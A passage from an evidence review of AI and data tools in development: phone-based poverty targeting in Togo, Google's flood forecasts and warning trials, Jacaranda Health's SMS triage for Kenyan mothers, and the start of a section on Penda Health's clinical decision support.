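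One reason is that everyone in the trial was already poor and rural, so there was little variation for a model to learn from. Poverty in Togo is also more concentrated in particular places than hunger or distress, and the phone models are good at detecting location. Preliminary results from a cash programme in Haiti are similar, with phone-based estimates of food security too noisy to show an effect.

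Novissi existed to help people through a sudden shock, but the phone model was designed to identify people who had been poor for a long time. Aiken and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a similar model might find the people whose consumption had fallen most in a crisis. The trial suggests that would be difficult. Location may be a better guide in some disasters, such as when cash is sent ahead of floods.

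### Consent, opacity and people without phones

The survey respondents agreed to let the researchers link their answers to their phone records, and applicants agreed to share their details with the programme. But the model scored 5.83 million phone numbers, most of which belonged to people who had agreed to neither. Lawson and colleagues accept that people do not expect their phone use to be used to measure their poverty, and they suggest that later programmes consider ways for people to opt in or out.

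The researchers reply that they replaced phone numbers with codes before the analysis, kept the records on secure university servers and gave the government only the final list. They acknowledge that someone could still identify some people from such records. Scoring only the people who applied would answer most of the objection, but the programme could not then have used the scores to text likely recipients and invite them to apply, and too few people were applying as it was.

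The model's opacity is harder to fix. Applicants it had not selected received no decision, and those who rang the helpline were told they might be considered later. Nobody could easily have told them why, since the score depended on hundreds of measures. A simpler rule, paying farm workers, would have reached about 12 of the 29 poorest households in the example, compared with 14 for the model. Some governments might reasonably accept that loss for a rule they can explain on the radio. The simplest rule based on phone records, paying those who spend least on calls and texts, was barely better than a lottery, and people could learn to cheat it.

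The researchers also checked whether the model wrongly excluded some groups more than others, and found no systematic bias against women or any ethnic or religious group. They checked only heads of households that had given a phone number. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) reports that the model's accuracy varied between regions.

The most serious objection concerns people without phones. In rural areas, 33% of women and 71% of men owned one in 2018–19, and 23% of households had none. Households that gave the survey no phone number were poorer, consuming $1.75 per person a day compared with $2.56 for those that gave one. The exclusion errors above cover only phone users, so they leave these households out.

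The programme let people without a phone register by putting their own SIM card into a neighbour's phone. This worked in Lomé, where eligibility depended on the voter register, but much less well in the rural phase, because a new SIM card has no history for a model to score. Aiken and colleagues could not match 27% of the registrations in November and December 2020 to earlier phone records, and they think new or rarely used SIM cards are the likely reason.

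Lawson and colleagues argue that registering people in person would have spread the virus, and that the risk of leaving some people out was smaller than the risk of responding too late. This is a good defence of what Togo did in 2020, but it would not justify a phone-only programme in normal times. *G2Px in Togo*, a study of the urban phase by Webster, Boko and Akogbeto for the World Bank, recommends an in-person option. Most of the six recipients in its focus group needed help to register and to access their money.

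### What Togo kept

GiveDirectly's payments ended in August 2021. The phone operators had shared their records as an exception because of the pandemic, and two years later Lawson and colleagues wrote that a longer-term arrangement still had to be worked out. Each new use would also need a new survey and new phone records. When Aiken and colleagues tested a model and phone records that were about 18 months out of date, the loss of accuracy was nearly as large as the method's advantage over geographic targeting.

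Only the university researchers had handled the phone records, which protected people's privacy but meant that the government had never run the most important step itself. The ministry's own technical unit had built the registration and payment platform, which has lasted longer. Novissi reached more than 142,000 people in 2024–25, according to Togo First's *Togo Begins Nationwide Cash Transfer Scheme for 700,000 Vulnerable Households* (2025). J-PAL's *Mass Digitization Of Government Transfers In Togo* describes a randomised evaluation of 57,000 Novissi recipients that covers digital payment and machine-learning targeting, so researchers may still be testing some version of the method.

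ASTRE, to which the World Bank committed $100 million in 2023, is now Togo's main anti-poverty programme. It follows a safety-net project that chose households by proxy means test, checked the choices with local communities and had reached about 60,000 households. Under the World Bank's *Technical Assessment*, ASTRE was to continue this approach and also use Novissi's "targeting innovation". The programme also planned to give smartphones to about 50,000 women who had none, a direct response to the problem of phone ownership.

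When the government began nationwide payments in December 2025, Togo First reported that the national statistics institute and a state development agency had used a proxy means test to choose the households. Its report doesn't mention phone records. The payments still go out by mobile money.

The number of households that will benefit is uncertain. The government announced payments of 25,000 CFA francs each to more than 700,000 households, but the 3.5 billion francs it budgeted would pay only 140,000. The scheme seems to be part of ASTRE, whose budget will rise almost ninefold to 31.56 billion francs in 2027, according to allAfrica's *Togo* (2026). That would be enough to pay all 700,000 households once.

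Dropping the phone model was probably the right decision for a permanent programme. In the national simulation, a proxy means test missed 37% of the poorest people and the phone model missed 50%. The model was useful because Togo had no household data and no safe way to collect any, and both problems have eased.

### Tests in other countries

The best evidence from elsewhere comes from Afghanistan, where the work began before Novissi's rural phase. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) tested whether phone records could have identified the households that qualified for an existing programme for the "ultra-poor", but nobody received money on the basis of these predictions. Accuracy was measured as the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen ultra-poor household as poorer than a randomly chosen other one, so guessing scores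 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The review *Poverty Mapping* (2026) gives scores of 0.68 for phone records, 0.71 for a consumption survey and 0.73 for an asset survey.

Other governments have used related methods for real payments. The Democratic Republic of Congo used phone-based estimates of wealth to choose cash recipients, and Nigeria used satellite maps of poverty to choose urban areas for subsidies. The trial paper on Togo mentions both programs but gives no results for either, so these examples show that other governments found the idea attractive but don't establish that it worked there.

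The Afghan study also found that combining phone records with survey data identified the ultra-poor more accurately than either did alone. Togo now has much of the survey data it lacked in 2020. Adding phone records to its proxy means test for households that consent would be a sensible next trial, if the operators agreed to share the records again.

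## Flood forecasts run by Google

The phone model in Togo served one cash programme for less than a year. Google's flood forecasts also began as a pilot, in India, but the company has kept paying for them. They now cover about 150 countries.

### From Patna to 150 countries

According to Fortune (2020), Google began working on floods in 2017 around Patna, the capital of Bihar, India's most flood-prone state. It worked with India's Central Water Commission, which forecasts floods and warns the public. *Ask a Scientist* (Hunt, 2026), Google's interview with the head of its flood team, dates the pilot to 2018. The first model relied on live river readings. The Google system described in *Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework* (2021) still worked only on large rivers with gauges, which measure a river's level or flow.

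| Date | Countries | People living in areas covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | India and Bangladesh | 245 million |
| 2023 | 80 | 460 million |
| November 2024 | 100 | 700 million |
| August 2026 | 150 | over 2 billion |

In 2023, Google extended its longest flood warning from 48 hours to seven days, as it announced in *Helping more people stay safe with flood forecasting*.

The last column counts the people who live in the mapped areas, whether or not they received a warning. Google gets the number by laying its flood risk maps over WorldPop's population maps, according to WorldPop. A farmer who has no phone and has never heard of Flood Hub, the free website that shows the forecasts, still counts as "covered".

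Some of the latest jump may also come from a change in what Google shows the public. Google's 2024 announcement, *How we're helping partners with improved and expanded AI-based flood forecasting*, gave a headline count of 100 countries, but Google was already offering experts forecasts for close to 250,000 points in 150 countries. Flood Hub now shows the public more than 240,000 locations in roughly 150 countries, according to Google's *Which countries are covered by the forecasts*.

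### How the forecasts work

Hydrologists usually tune a flood model to each river, using years of measurements from that river. But only a few percent of the world's river basins have a gauge, and poorer countries tend to have the shortest public records.

Google's river model is trained on thousands of basins at once. If gauged rivers that drain steep clay hills rise within a day of heavy rain, while those that drain flat, sandy land barely rise, a model trained on many of both can predict that an ungauged river in steep clay hills will also rise quickly.

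The model consists of two long short-term memory networks, a type of neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary. The first reads the past year of daily weather over the land that drains into the river, along with fixed facts about that land, such as its terrain. The second takes the first network's summary and the weather forecast for the coming week, and estimates the river's flow on each day. The version that Google tested against other forecasts takes no measurements from the river as input, so it works the same way whether or not the river has a gauge.

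An inundation model then turns the flow into a map of the land likely to flood. Google Research publishes the maps on Flood Hub and, in many countries, sends alerts through Search, Maps and Android phones.

Google needed another method to forecast flash floods in cities, because few cities have sensors that record them. It used its Gemini model to extract 2.6 million past floods from more than 5 million news reports, and trained a new model on those floods. Flood Hub now forecasts urban flash floods up to 24 hours ahead. Because the training data come from news reports, they are probably thinnest in cities with the fewest reporters.

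### The accuracy test

Google compared the river model with the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), the European Union's worldwide forecasting service, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) operates. *Nature* published the test as *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024). The preprint, *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (2023), gives detailed results. Three co-authors work at ECMWF, so the test is unlikely to have been rigged against GloFAS.

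The researchers withheld data from some of their 5,680 gauges, trained the model on the rest, and checked its predictions at the withheld gauges in years left out of its training. They repeated this with different gauges withheld. GloFAS had an easier test, because its builders had already tuned it on some of the same rivers and years.

The table shows how often Google's model had the higher F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, when both systems estimated the current day's flow. A five-year flood is a flow that the river reaches once every five years on average.

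| Size of flood | Gauges where Google's model did better | Gauges where it did better or equally well |
|---|---|---|
| One-year | 64% | 65% |
| Two-year | 70% | 73% |
| Five-year | 60% | 73% |
| Ten-year | 49% | 76% |

For all but the ten-year floods, Google's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates. Five more days of warning can help people harvest a field or move cattle before a flood.

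Both systems still miss many floods. For five-year floods in South America, the average F1 was 0.21 for Google's model and 0.15 for GloFAS. If precision and recall were both 0.21, Google's model would catch about one such flood in five, and about four in five of its warnings would be wrong. Some of these errors would be near misses, such as a warning for a river that reached only its four-year level. Google's model did best in the South West Pacific, with an average F1 of 0.46. In Asia, where the project began, its lead over GloFAS for five-year floods was not significant at the 1% threshold that Nearing and colleagues used (p = 0.04).

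It is also hard to know which system will forecast a given river better. The researchers trained a program to predict this from each basin's features, and it wrongly chose Google's model for 68% of the rivers where GloFAS was better.

Google has since improved the model and says the November 2024 version is as accurate seven days ahead as the earlier one was at five.

### Whether warnings reached villages in Bihar

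Forecast accuracy is level 1 evidence. Warnings also have to reach people, and only about one in five respondents used a smartphone in a 2019 survey of 81 flood-affected villages in Bihar, according to J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India*.

The economists Maulik Jagnani and Rohini Pande have been working with Google on this problem. In 2019 they registered a study, *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool*, that sent alerts to village leaders in six districts. They later used paid local volunteers, who spread each alert by loudspeaker, by phone and door to door. Yuganter, a charity in Bihar, trains the volunteers.

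The trial covers 319 panchayats, local councils that each govern two to five villages. A computer randomly assigned 160 of them to have volunteers, and the other 159 received only Google's alerts on Android phones. IDinsight interviewed 5,582 households for the 2023 round. The table is based on its report, *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar* (2025), and the first two rows are calculated from the increases given there.

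| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per household without volunteers | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Alerts per household with volunteers | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| How much likelier households with volunteers were to get any alert | 26% | 71% |
| How much likelier they were to get one before the water came | 45% | 83% |
| How much likelier they were to trust the alerts completely | 56% | 91% |

In the villages that relied on phones, the average household heard less than one alert in a flood season, although Google's figures count everyone there as covered. The volunteers clearly made a difference, but the evidence that people then acted on the alerts is weaker. J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia* reports that inland households with volunteers were 42.8% more likely to protect themselves before a flood than inland households without them. It gives no figure for households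 nearer the river, where the effect may have been smaller.

Households with volunteers spent 6,890 rupees less on treating illness, which IDinsight calls a 35.51% decrease, and 1,730 rupees less on treating injuries, a decrease of 8.92%. Both percentages imply the same starting figure of about 19,400 rupees, so they are probably shares of total medical spending, which would have fallen by 44%. That is a very large effect for a few extra warnings, and it would be wise to wait for the full paper before relying on it.

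The researchers also estimate that each dollar spent on the programme would save households between $12.14 and $36.43 in medical costs in a severe flood season. The upper figure is three times the lower, so the range probably comes from different assumptions rather than statistical uncertainty. Few seasons are severe, so the average return would be lower.

Among households that suffered the worst flooding, those with volunteers scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on an index of economic well-being, enough to move a household from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Households with volunteers were also less likely to borrow or draw on savings. This comparison is fair if the researchers measured flooding from satellite images, but less fair if they asked households, because a well-warned household may describe the same flood as milder.

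These results are all early, and the trial is registered to end in July 2026. Jagnani and Pande helped build the warning system they are evaluating. In *Including vulnerable communities in extreme weather early warning systems*, they call it an open question whether the system saves lives and property.

The trial tests the effect of volunteers, since both groups had Google's forecasts. Volunteers would probably achieve little with useless forecasts, so the results are also indirect evidence that the forecasts are useful. But nobody has compared volunteers who share Google's forecasts with volunteers who share the Indian government's.

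### Cash before the flood

People who hear a warning may still be unable to act on it. *From early warnings to anticipatory action* (Pelumi and Ogunwumi, 2026) describes families in Nigeria's Kogi State who know a flood is coming but lack the money to move their belongings or leave. Several aid groups have therefore tried paying people when a forecast crosses a set threshold.

Before the 2024 floods in Kogi, Nigeria, GiveDirectly, the charity that funded Togo's rural payments, enrolled people in six flood-prone wards and planned to send each of them $105 once Google's forecasts showed 20% of a community's land flooding. GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) says in its summary that over 4,600 people received the money before the flood peaked, but later reports that 3,250 did, between 29 August and 6 October. The other 1,400 were paid on 24 October,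 three days after the peak, because of delays in checking identities.

GiveDirectly reports that weekly incomes more than doubled and that the share of people facing food shortages fell from 97% to 7%. Google repeats these results in its August 2026 interview as evidence that Flood Hub helps communities. But the results come from comparing the same people before and after, with no comparison group, and hunger in farming areas changes with the seasons. Recipients also got a second payment of $210 after the flood, so the forecast might have contributed little even if the improvement was real.

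All 53 communities that GiveDirectly chose did flood. But it had chosen them because they were among the most exposed, so paying everyone there in early September, without a forecast, might have worked as well.

Forecasts can also trigger payments for floods that don't come. In Mozambique, GiveDirectly sent $225 each to 4,183 people in 11 villages when a Google-based forecast predicted dangerous river levels during Cyclone Freddy, but severe floods never reached those villages. The recipients could still use the money, about $940,000 in total, so a false alarm does less harm when it triggers cash payments than when it triggers an evacuation.

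Google.org paid for the best trial in Nigeria, but the trial did not test Google's forecasts. The International Rescue Committee (2023), an aid agency, gave farming households in Adamawa state about $450 in 2022, some before the floods and some about two months later. The payments depended on a platform the agency built with Nigerian weather and water agencies. According to Rest of World's *AI Forecasts Unlock Aid for Farmers Before Floods Strike*, households paid early bought more farm supplies and animals than those paid late, though they had also had about two more months to spend the money.

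Evidence from elsewhere supports giving cash early in general. *The importance of being early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) found that households in Bangladesh that received cash about five days before a flood peaked lost fewer assets and were better off three months later. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial in Bangladesh and Nepal, found that cash given within days of a flood improved food security and mental well-being more than the same cash given months later. Any reasonably good forecast could trigger such payments.

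GiveDirectly planned a 2026 trial in northern Bangladesh, partly funded by Google.org, to measure the effects of the warning and the money separately. Some families would receive $85 before a flood and some after it, a third group would get only a warning, and a fourth would get nothing. Nobody seems to have published results yet. A dry year would leave little to measure, and the river island that Rest of World visited did not have its usual floods in 2025.

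### Who can change or stop the service

Google decides where Flood Hub operates, when it raises an alert and whether it continues. The company does not seem to have publicly promised to give notice before closing the service. Google Research's *Flood Hub* describes the forecasts as approximate and refers users to official sources. This leaves governments responsible for warning people, but they have no control over the tool.

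National weather agencies can import Google's forecasts into their own systems for free. Google has also released its river-modelling framework as open source, so an agency can add its own river data and produce its own forecasts. Training the research version of the model took about ten hours on a single graphics processor. Running the model every day would be harder, because an agency would need staff to keep the weather data coming in and to notice when something breaks. No agency could take over Google's alerts on Android phones.

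If Google withdrew, countries with no capable forecasting centre would therefore lose the most. Bangladesh has its own centre, which warns three days ahead, while Google warns up to seven days ahead. In Nigeria, a flood forecast for the Benue River triggered the release of $7 million for early action in September 2025, and the flood came as predicted. Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria's National After-Activation Review* (2025) describes a trigger based on both GloFAS and Flood Hub, but the World Food Programme's *Anticipatory Action to Mitigate the Impact of Flooding in Nigeria* (2025) mentions only a GloFAS forecast. The money would probably have gone out without Google. ECMWF also introduced its own AI river model in *AIFL* (2026), so publicly funded forecasts may catch up.

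Bihar's volunteers are more vulnerable to losing funding than the forecasts are. The trial's registration lists 30 November 2025 as the end of the intervention, and nobody seems to have said who has paid the volunteers since.

One defense of Google running the forecasts is that no local body would have paid for them, which is mostly right for the river model. A model for ungauged rivers has to learn from gauges in other countries, so it makes little sense for each agency to build its own. Hydrologists made forecasting ungauged rivers a priority from 2003 to 2012 but reported little progress. The World Bank estimated that better flood warnings in developing countries would save 23,000 lives a year, yet in 2022 only half of the world's countries had early warning systems for several kinds of disaster.

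The reply is weaker for the rest of the service. European governments pay for GloFAS, and ICIMOD, an intergovernmental body for the Himalayan region, is helping to set up a long-term warning system in north Bihar, according to its *Notes from the field* (2026). Google's model also depends on public bodies. It uses weather data from ECMWF, NASA and the US weather service, and it was trained on river records that governments collected.

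Google can also pay for the service without keeping sole control of it. At very little cost, it could promise a year's notice before any closure or agree with ECMWF on a handover. Nigerian officials and aid agencies who reviewed the 2025 payments called for early action that Nigerians lead and finance themselves. They could do that while still using Google's forecasts alongside others.

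## Answering mothers' text messages in Kenya

PROMPTS, a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers, began in Kenya and belongs to Jacaranda Health, a non-profit based in Nairobi. Google, by contrast, could close Flood Hub without asking any of the countries that use it. Jacaranda employs the engineers and helpdesk nurses and has changed the AI several times. *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers* (Williams, 2026) reports that, by Jacaranda's own count, the service had reached 4.4 million mothers in Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria and Tanzania by 20 November 2026.

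PROMPTS started as a checklist that community health workers went through with women after childbirth, according to *The role of the community of purpose in maternal mHealth interventions*. There were too few workers to visit everyone, so Jacaranda turned the checklist into text messages and added a helpdesk to answer questions. Women now sign up at public clinics. They get 10 to 40 texts a month during pregnancy and about 10 a month in the baby's first year, and they can text back from any phone.

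Mothers texted back more than Jacaranda expected. They were soon sending more than 1,000 questions a day, and in 2019 Jacaranda added its first AI program to send pre-written replies and sort messages by urgency, according to IDRC, a Canadian public body that funds research in poorer countries. As with SAHELI, the AI took over part of a job that staff were already doing.

### How TRIM-AI ranked the messages

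By 2022 PROMPTS was receiving about 1.1 million texts a month. Many mixed Swahili and English in one sentence, with slang and abbreviations. The existing AI translated every message into English with Google Translate and then sorted it with an off-the-shelf Google model, so a bad translation could cause errors in every later step. In June 2022 Jacaranda began using TRIM-AI, which Yadav and other researchers at Pennsylvania State University had built with Jacaranda's staff.

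Zhang, Guo and colleagues describe the method in *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya*. They started from XLM-RoBERTa, the multilingual model that Insecurity Insight's classifier also uses, and trained it further on 939,819 unsorted messages to adapt it to the way mothers write. They then trained it on 107,714 messages that helpdesk staff had sorted into 58 types, such as bleeding or back pain.

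For each new message, TRIM-AI estimates the probability that it belongs to each type. Experts had given each type a risk score, and the program averages these scores, weighted by the probabilities. For example, if bleeding has a risk score of 10 and back pain a score of 3, a message that is 40% likely to be about bleeding and 60% likely to be about back pain scores 5.8. Staff see it sooner than a message that is certainly about back pain, which scores 3, even though the first message is also more likely to be about back pain than bleeding.

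If the model is more than 75% confident of a message's type, the mother immediately gets a fixed, clinician-approved reply. PROMPTS then sends a message to check whether the reply answered her question. If she says yes, the case closes. If she gives any other answer or doesn't reply, a staff member follows up.

### The 17%, 12% and 90% figures

Yadav sums up the results in his slides as a 17% improvement in predictive accuracy, a 12% cut in the helpdesk's workload and a 90% cut in cost. The published papers support some of these figures much better than others.

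Zhang and colleagues attribute the 17% to a two-week field test against the Google-based system. They randomly assigned each incoming message to one of the two systems and compared how often mothers said the automatic reply had answered their question. The conference paper shows the five types of message on which TRIM-AI did best, with leads of 8 to 40 percentage points. Those leads average 17.1 points, which is probably where the 17% comes from.

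The workshop version of *TRIM-AI*, by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, gives results for 19 types of message. TRIM-AI did better than the old system on nine, worse on nine and equally well on one. Overall, mothers said yes to 79.5% of TRIM-AI's replies and 78.9% of the old system's. With 7,311 messages in the test, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The 40-point lead was on questions about jaundice in babies, and the percentages are consistent with a total of as few as nine messages.

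In laboratory tests on labelled messages held back from training, TRIM-AI put 77.5% into the right type, compared with 59.8% for the old system. The lead may have disappeared in the field partly because mothers only judged replies that a system was confident enough to send, which were mostly to easy messages. A better model might also be confident more often and so answer more mothers, but the share of yes replies would not show that.

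Neither test shows whether urgent cases got help sooner. When TRIM-AI labelled a message as bleeding, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the old system. Zhang and colleagues don't give recall for individual message types, so they don't show what share of the messages about bleeding TRIM-AI caught. That share matters more in an emergency, because missing a woman who is bleeding is worse than a false alarm. Penn State cites Jacaranda as saying that staff call mothers within an hour of a flagged message and that 85% of these mothers go to hospital. Some would have gone anyway, and there is no comparison group to show how many.

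The 12% is an estimate by a senior official at the charity, and the paper gives no data to support it. The official credited the automatic replies built on top of TRIM-AI, and was presumably comparing the workload with what it was before they were introduced.

The 90% cut has no stated baseline, and the paper's own cost figures contradict it. Monthly costs fell from $819 for the Google model and translation to $632 for TRIM-AI, a cut of 23%. PROMPTS had 350,000 active users at the time, so $632 a month was about a fifth of a cent per user, and even a real 90% cut would hardly have changed Jacaranda's budget.

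### Jacaranda's own language models

TRIM-AI could only choose among fixed replies, so every pregnant woman who asked about headaches got the same text, whatever else she had mentioned. In 2024 Jacaranda completed UlizaLlama, a large language model for health questions in Swahili. According to the news outlet Context, Jacaranda built it on Llama 3, which Meta lets others download and adapt. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, supplied the databases. It says Jacaranda taught the model Swahili, then trained it on more than a million health questions and answers, after which the model could respond to 70% of incoming questions.

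Jacaranda Health says that an organisation with a small team and budget can run a model of this kind on its own servers, train it on its own subject in its users' language, and keep sensitive messages in-house. These are good reasons to build one for a service that handles questions about miscarriage and contraception.

Google's charitable arm gave Jacaranda $1.4 million and sent seven technical experts to join the Nairobi team for part of 2024, according to The Standard's *Jacaranda to roll out AI-driven initiatives to improve healthcare systems*. Their tasks included tailoring replies to each woman's medical history and circumstances. Microsoft Research had also worked with Jacaranda and Strathmore University on models for sorting the messages.

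The model has since changed again. MIT Solve's *PROMPTS*, Jacaranda's 2026 competition entry, describes a system based on Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models. The system handles more than 15,000 questions a day, answering the common ones itself and passing riskier ones to nurses. It now does the sorting TRIM-AI used to do, so TRIM-AI has probably gone out of use. If so, it ended better than the Los Angeles algorithm, because the service it was built for carried on and replaced it.

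The change also brought a new risk, because a clinician can check a fixed reply once, but a language model writes a new one each time and can make a new mistake. Jacaranda doesn't seem to have published a controlled comparison of fixed and generated replies.

### What the trials found

Two randomised trials have tested the text service. The earlier trial, reported in *A Short Message Service (SMS) increases postpartum care-seeking behavior* (Jones, Kimenju and colleagues, 2020), tested a forerunner of PROMPTS on fewer than 1,000 new mothers in Kiambu County. Mothers who got the texts sought more care after the birth and were more likely to use family planning.

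The main evidence comes from Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*. They recruited 6,139 pregnant women at 40 health facilities in eight counties in late 2021. They randomly chose which facilities would offer PROMPTS. At those that did, 85% of women later reported getting advice by text, compared with 9% at the others. Interviewers phoned the women late in pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after the birth. The p-values in the table adjust for differences between women and between facilities.

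| What women reported | Without PROMPTS | With PROMPTS | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of labour they could list | 1.81 | 2.04 | <0.001 |
| Correct answers on danger signs after birth | 68% | 68% | 0.74 |
| Number of antenatal visits | 4.65 | 4.73 | 0.16 |
| At least four antenatal visits | 78% | 82% | 0.023 |
| Recommended number of postnatal visits | 41% | 48% | <0.001 |
| Sought care for their own danger sign after birth | 14% | 16% | 0.015 |
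| Sought care for a danger sign in the baby | 22% | 23% | 0.36 |
| Baby always sleeps on its back | 3% | 5% | <0.001 |
| Breastfeeding only | 93% | 94% | 0.14 |

Vatsa and colleagues grouped the outcomes into six areas and gave each a combined score. Five scores improved, by 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations, about as much as Togo's cash payments improved food security and mental health. The exception was seeking care for danger signs.

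Without the statistical adjustment, the effects were about the same size, but only those on knowledge and newborn care remained significant. Adjusting is reasonable with only 40 facilities, since a few unusual hospitals can add a lot of noise. But because the significance of the clinic visit results depends on the adjustment, the evidence for them is less firm than the published summary suggests. The biggest change, in postnatal visits, was also in an outcome that the researchers had not registered in advance. The closest registered outcome, the share of women who had at least one postnatal visit that covered their own health, rose from 64% to 69%, but this was no longer significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

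This is fairly good level 3 evidence that the service changes behaviour a little, although all the answers were self-reported and the women knew whether they were getting texts. It isn't level 4 evidence, because the trial was too small to detect an effect on deaths or serious illness.

None of the effect can be credited to the AI specifically. Women at the chosen facilities got the texts, the appointment reminders and the helpdesk together, and Vatsa and colleagues write that further research would have to separate their effects. The women were on average 30 weeks pregnant when they joined, so most had given their last interview by the time TRIM-AI went live in June 2022. The language models came two years later. Sorting messages by urgency should also help most with danger signs, the one area where the trial found no clear improvement.

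The better argument for the AI is that the helpdesk could not exist at this scale without it. At three minutes each, 15,000 questions a day would take nurses 750 hours to answer. But even an affordable helpdesk could add little to the benefit of the texts. Jacaranda could test this by randomly assigning new users to receive the texts with or without the helpdesk, though it might reasonably refuse to withhold a line that women use in emergencies. Comparing the language model with the old fixed replies would raise fewer objections.

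Some published claims for PROMPTS go well beyond the trial results. AI4D, a research funding programme, credits it with a 20% increase in attendance at prenatal checkups. In the larger trial, the number of prenatal visits did not change significantly, and the 20% looks like a mislabelled version of the 18% relative gain in recommended postnatal visits. Mulago Foundation, a funder, reports in its profile *Jacaranda Health* (updated September 2025) that 88% of PROMPTS mothers made at least four prenatal visits, compared with 57% of women nationally. But women join PROMPTS at clinics, so they are already getting care. A fairer comparison is with women in the trial at facilities without PROMPTS, 78% of whom made four visits.

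### Finding and fixing faults

Jacaranda has published more about its repairs than most organisations. It tracks five simple measures, including the share of texts that arrive and the share of questions that get resolved. Williams reports that in Ghana, the system's response time rose from under 2 seconds to 45 seconds over a month. The usual monitors raised no alarm because nothing was offline. Engineers found that about 5% of the 27,000 mothers enrolled there had no pregnancy status on record. The software kept retrying those records, which slowed the service for everyone until the engineers fixed the problem.

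In 2024 Jacaranda noticed that a few mothers had each sent more than 100 questions in six months. They were repeating questions because replies were slow, though a simple count of messages would have made them look like the most engaged users. The model had low confidence on those topics and had passed the questions to the human helpdesk, where they waited. Jacaranda retrained the model on more topics, and replies got faster.

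Jacaranda chose these stories itself, and both end well. They still show staff who could read the conversation logs and change the code doing a kind of maintenance that nobody has documented for SAHELI.

### Who controls PROMPTS and who pays

Jacaranda meets most of the definition of local ownership in Kenya. It decides which model to use and when to replace it. It has dropped a Google product and probably one from a university. It depends on American companies for the underlying models, but Meta and Google cannot take back a model that Jacaranda has already downloaded.

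Ownership is less local in Nigeria, where Jacaranda's partner eHealth Africa describes a pilot with 25,000 mothers in Kano State. Jacaranda extended its model to Hausa and Yoruba for the pilot, and the mothers depend on engineers in Nairobi.

Jacaranda reaches mothers through Kenya's government. By November 2021, under arrangements with regional and national officials, more than 900 health facilities were enrolling women. But the Mulago Foundation says Jacaranda still largely runs the Kenyan service. It hopes that governments will eventually enrol the mothers, manage the helpdesk and negotiate with phone companies, while Jacaranda looks after the software. Ghana is closer to this, as its government has committed to cover costs such as helpdesk staff.

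Funding is the program's weak point. PROMPTS costs about $2.50 per mother. Kenya's counties pay 10% of that, and philanthropy pays the rest. Jacaranda's earlier estimate, which Vatsa and colleagues quote, was 74 cents. That estimate doesn't list helpdesk staff, which may explain part of the difference. The newer AI may explain some more, since the Mulago Foundation lists computing among the costs Jacaranda wants to cut.

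In 2022 about 28,000 women were joining each month. At that rate and today's cost, donors would have to give about $760,000 a year, and enrolment has grown since. Nearly all the donors named in public accounts are foreign, including the Mulago Foundation, Google's charitable arm, IDRC and the Rockefeller Foundation.

It is unclear how the 2025 aid cuts affected PROMPTS. Its named donors are mostly private foundations, which the cuts did not affect directly, but the public clinics that enrol the mothers may have lost money or staff. The Mulago Foundation's profile mentions no damage and includes a prediction that PROMPTS would pass 5 million mothers by 2027. The service has kept growing, and 4.4 million women have enrolled in total. In 2022 fewer than half of those who had ever joined were active users, so perhaps two million at most are using it now.

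If the donors left, Kenya's counties would have to pay ten times as much per mother as they do now. Jacaranda was aiming to cut the cost to $1.50 per mother in 2026, which would reduce the increase to six times what counties pay now.

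## A language model that checks clinicians' decisions in Nairobi

Penda Health, a private company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, also depends on a language model, but patients never see its output. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during the visit and warns the clinician of possible mistakes. Of the seven cases, it comes closest to advanced AI, because it runs on a general-purpose OpenAI model that Penda did not train or adapt.

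Penda has 16 clinics and more than 1,000 patient visits a day. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, treat most of the patients, often with no doctor to consult.

### When it runs and who decides

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of software that Penda has tried for guiding its officers. The first gave fixed reminders for a few common conditions and worked well for those, but could not help with the rest. In February 2024 Penda added a language model that officers could consult by clicking a button, but they used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored good advice. In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that runs automatically.

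It runs whenever an officer finishes typing in the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines part of the patient's record and moves on. The record software sends the model everything entered so far, without the patient's identifying details, along with instructions that Penda wrote. These describe its clinics, summarise Kenyan treatment guidelines and give examples of minor and serious problems.

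When an officer prescribes an antibiotic for a child with an ordinary cold and leaves the medicines field, the model returns a colour, a reason and a suggestion, usually within three seconds. Green appears as a tick and means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red brings up a message that the officer must acknowledge before going on, but the officer can still prescribe the antibiotic. If the officer removes it, the model checks the record again.

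Much of the work went into timing and wording. Penda first planned to check the record when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the treatment and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also gave red warnings for short patient histories, which would have forced officers to write far more than Penda's practice allowed, so Penda relaxed that rule but kept red warnings for missing vital signs. A fault also made the software run a new check each time an officer closed a red warning, which could produce a string of pointless pop-ups.

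### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers in each of 15 clinics. This was a randomised trial as this report uses the term, although Korom and colleagues call it a quality improvement study. They compared visits to 57 officers with the tool and 49 without it. They report 39,849 visits, but their two groups add up to 39,579.

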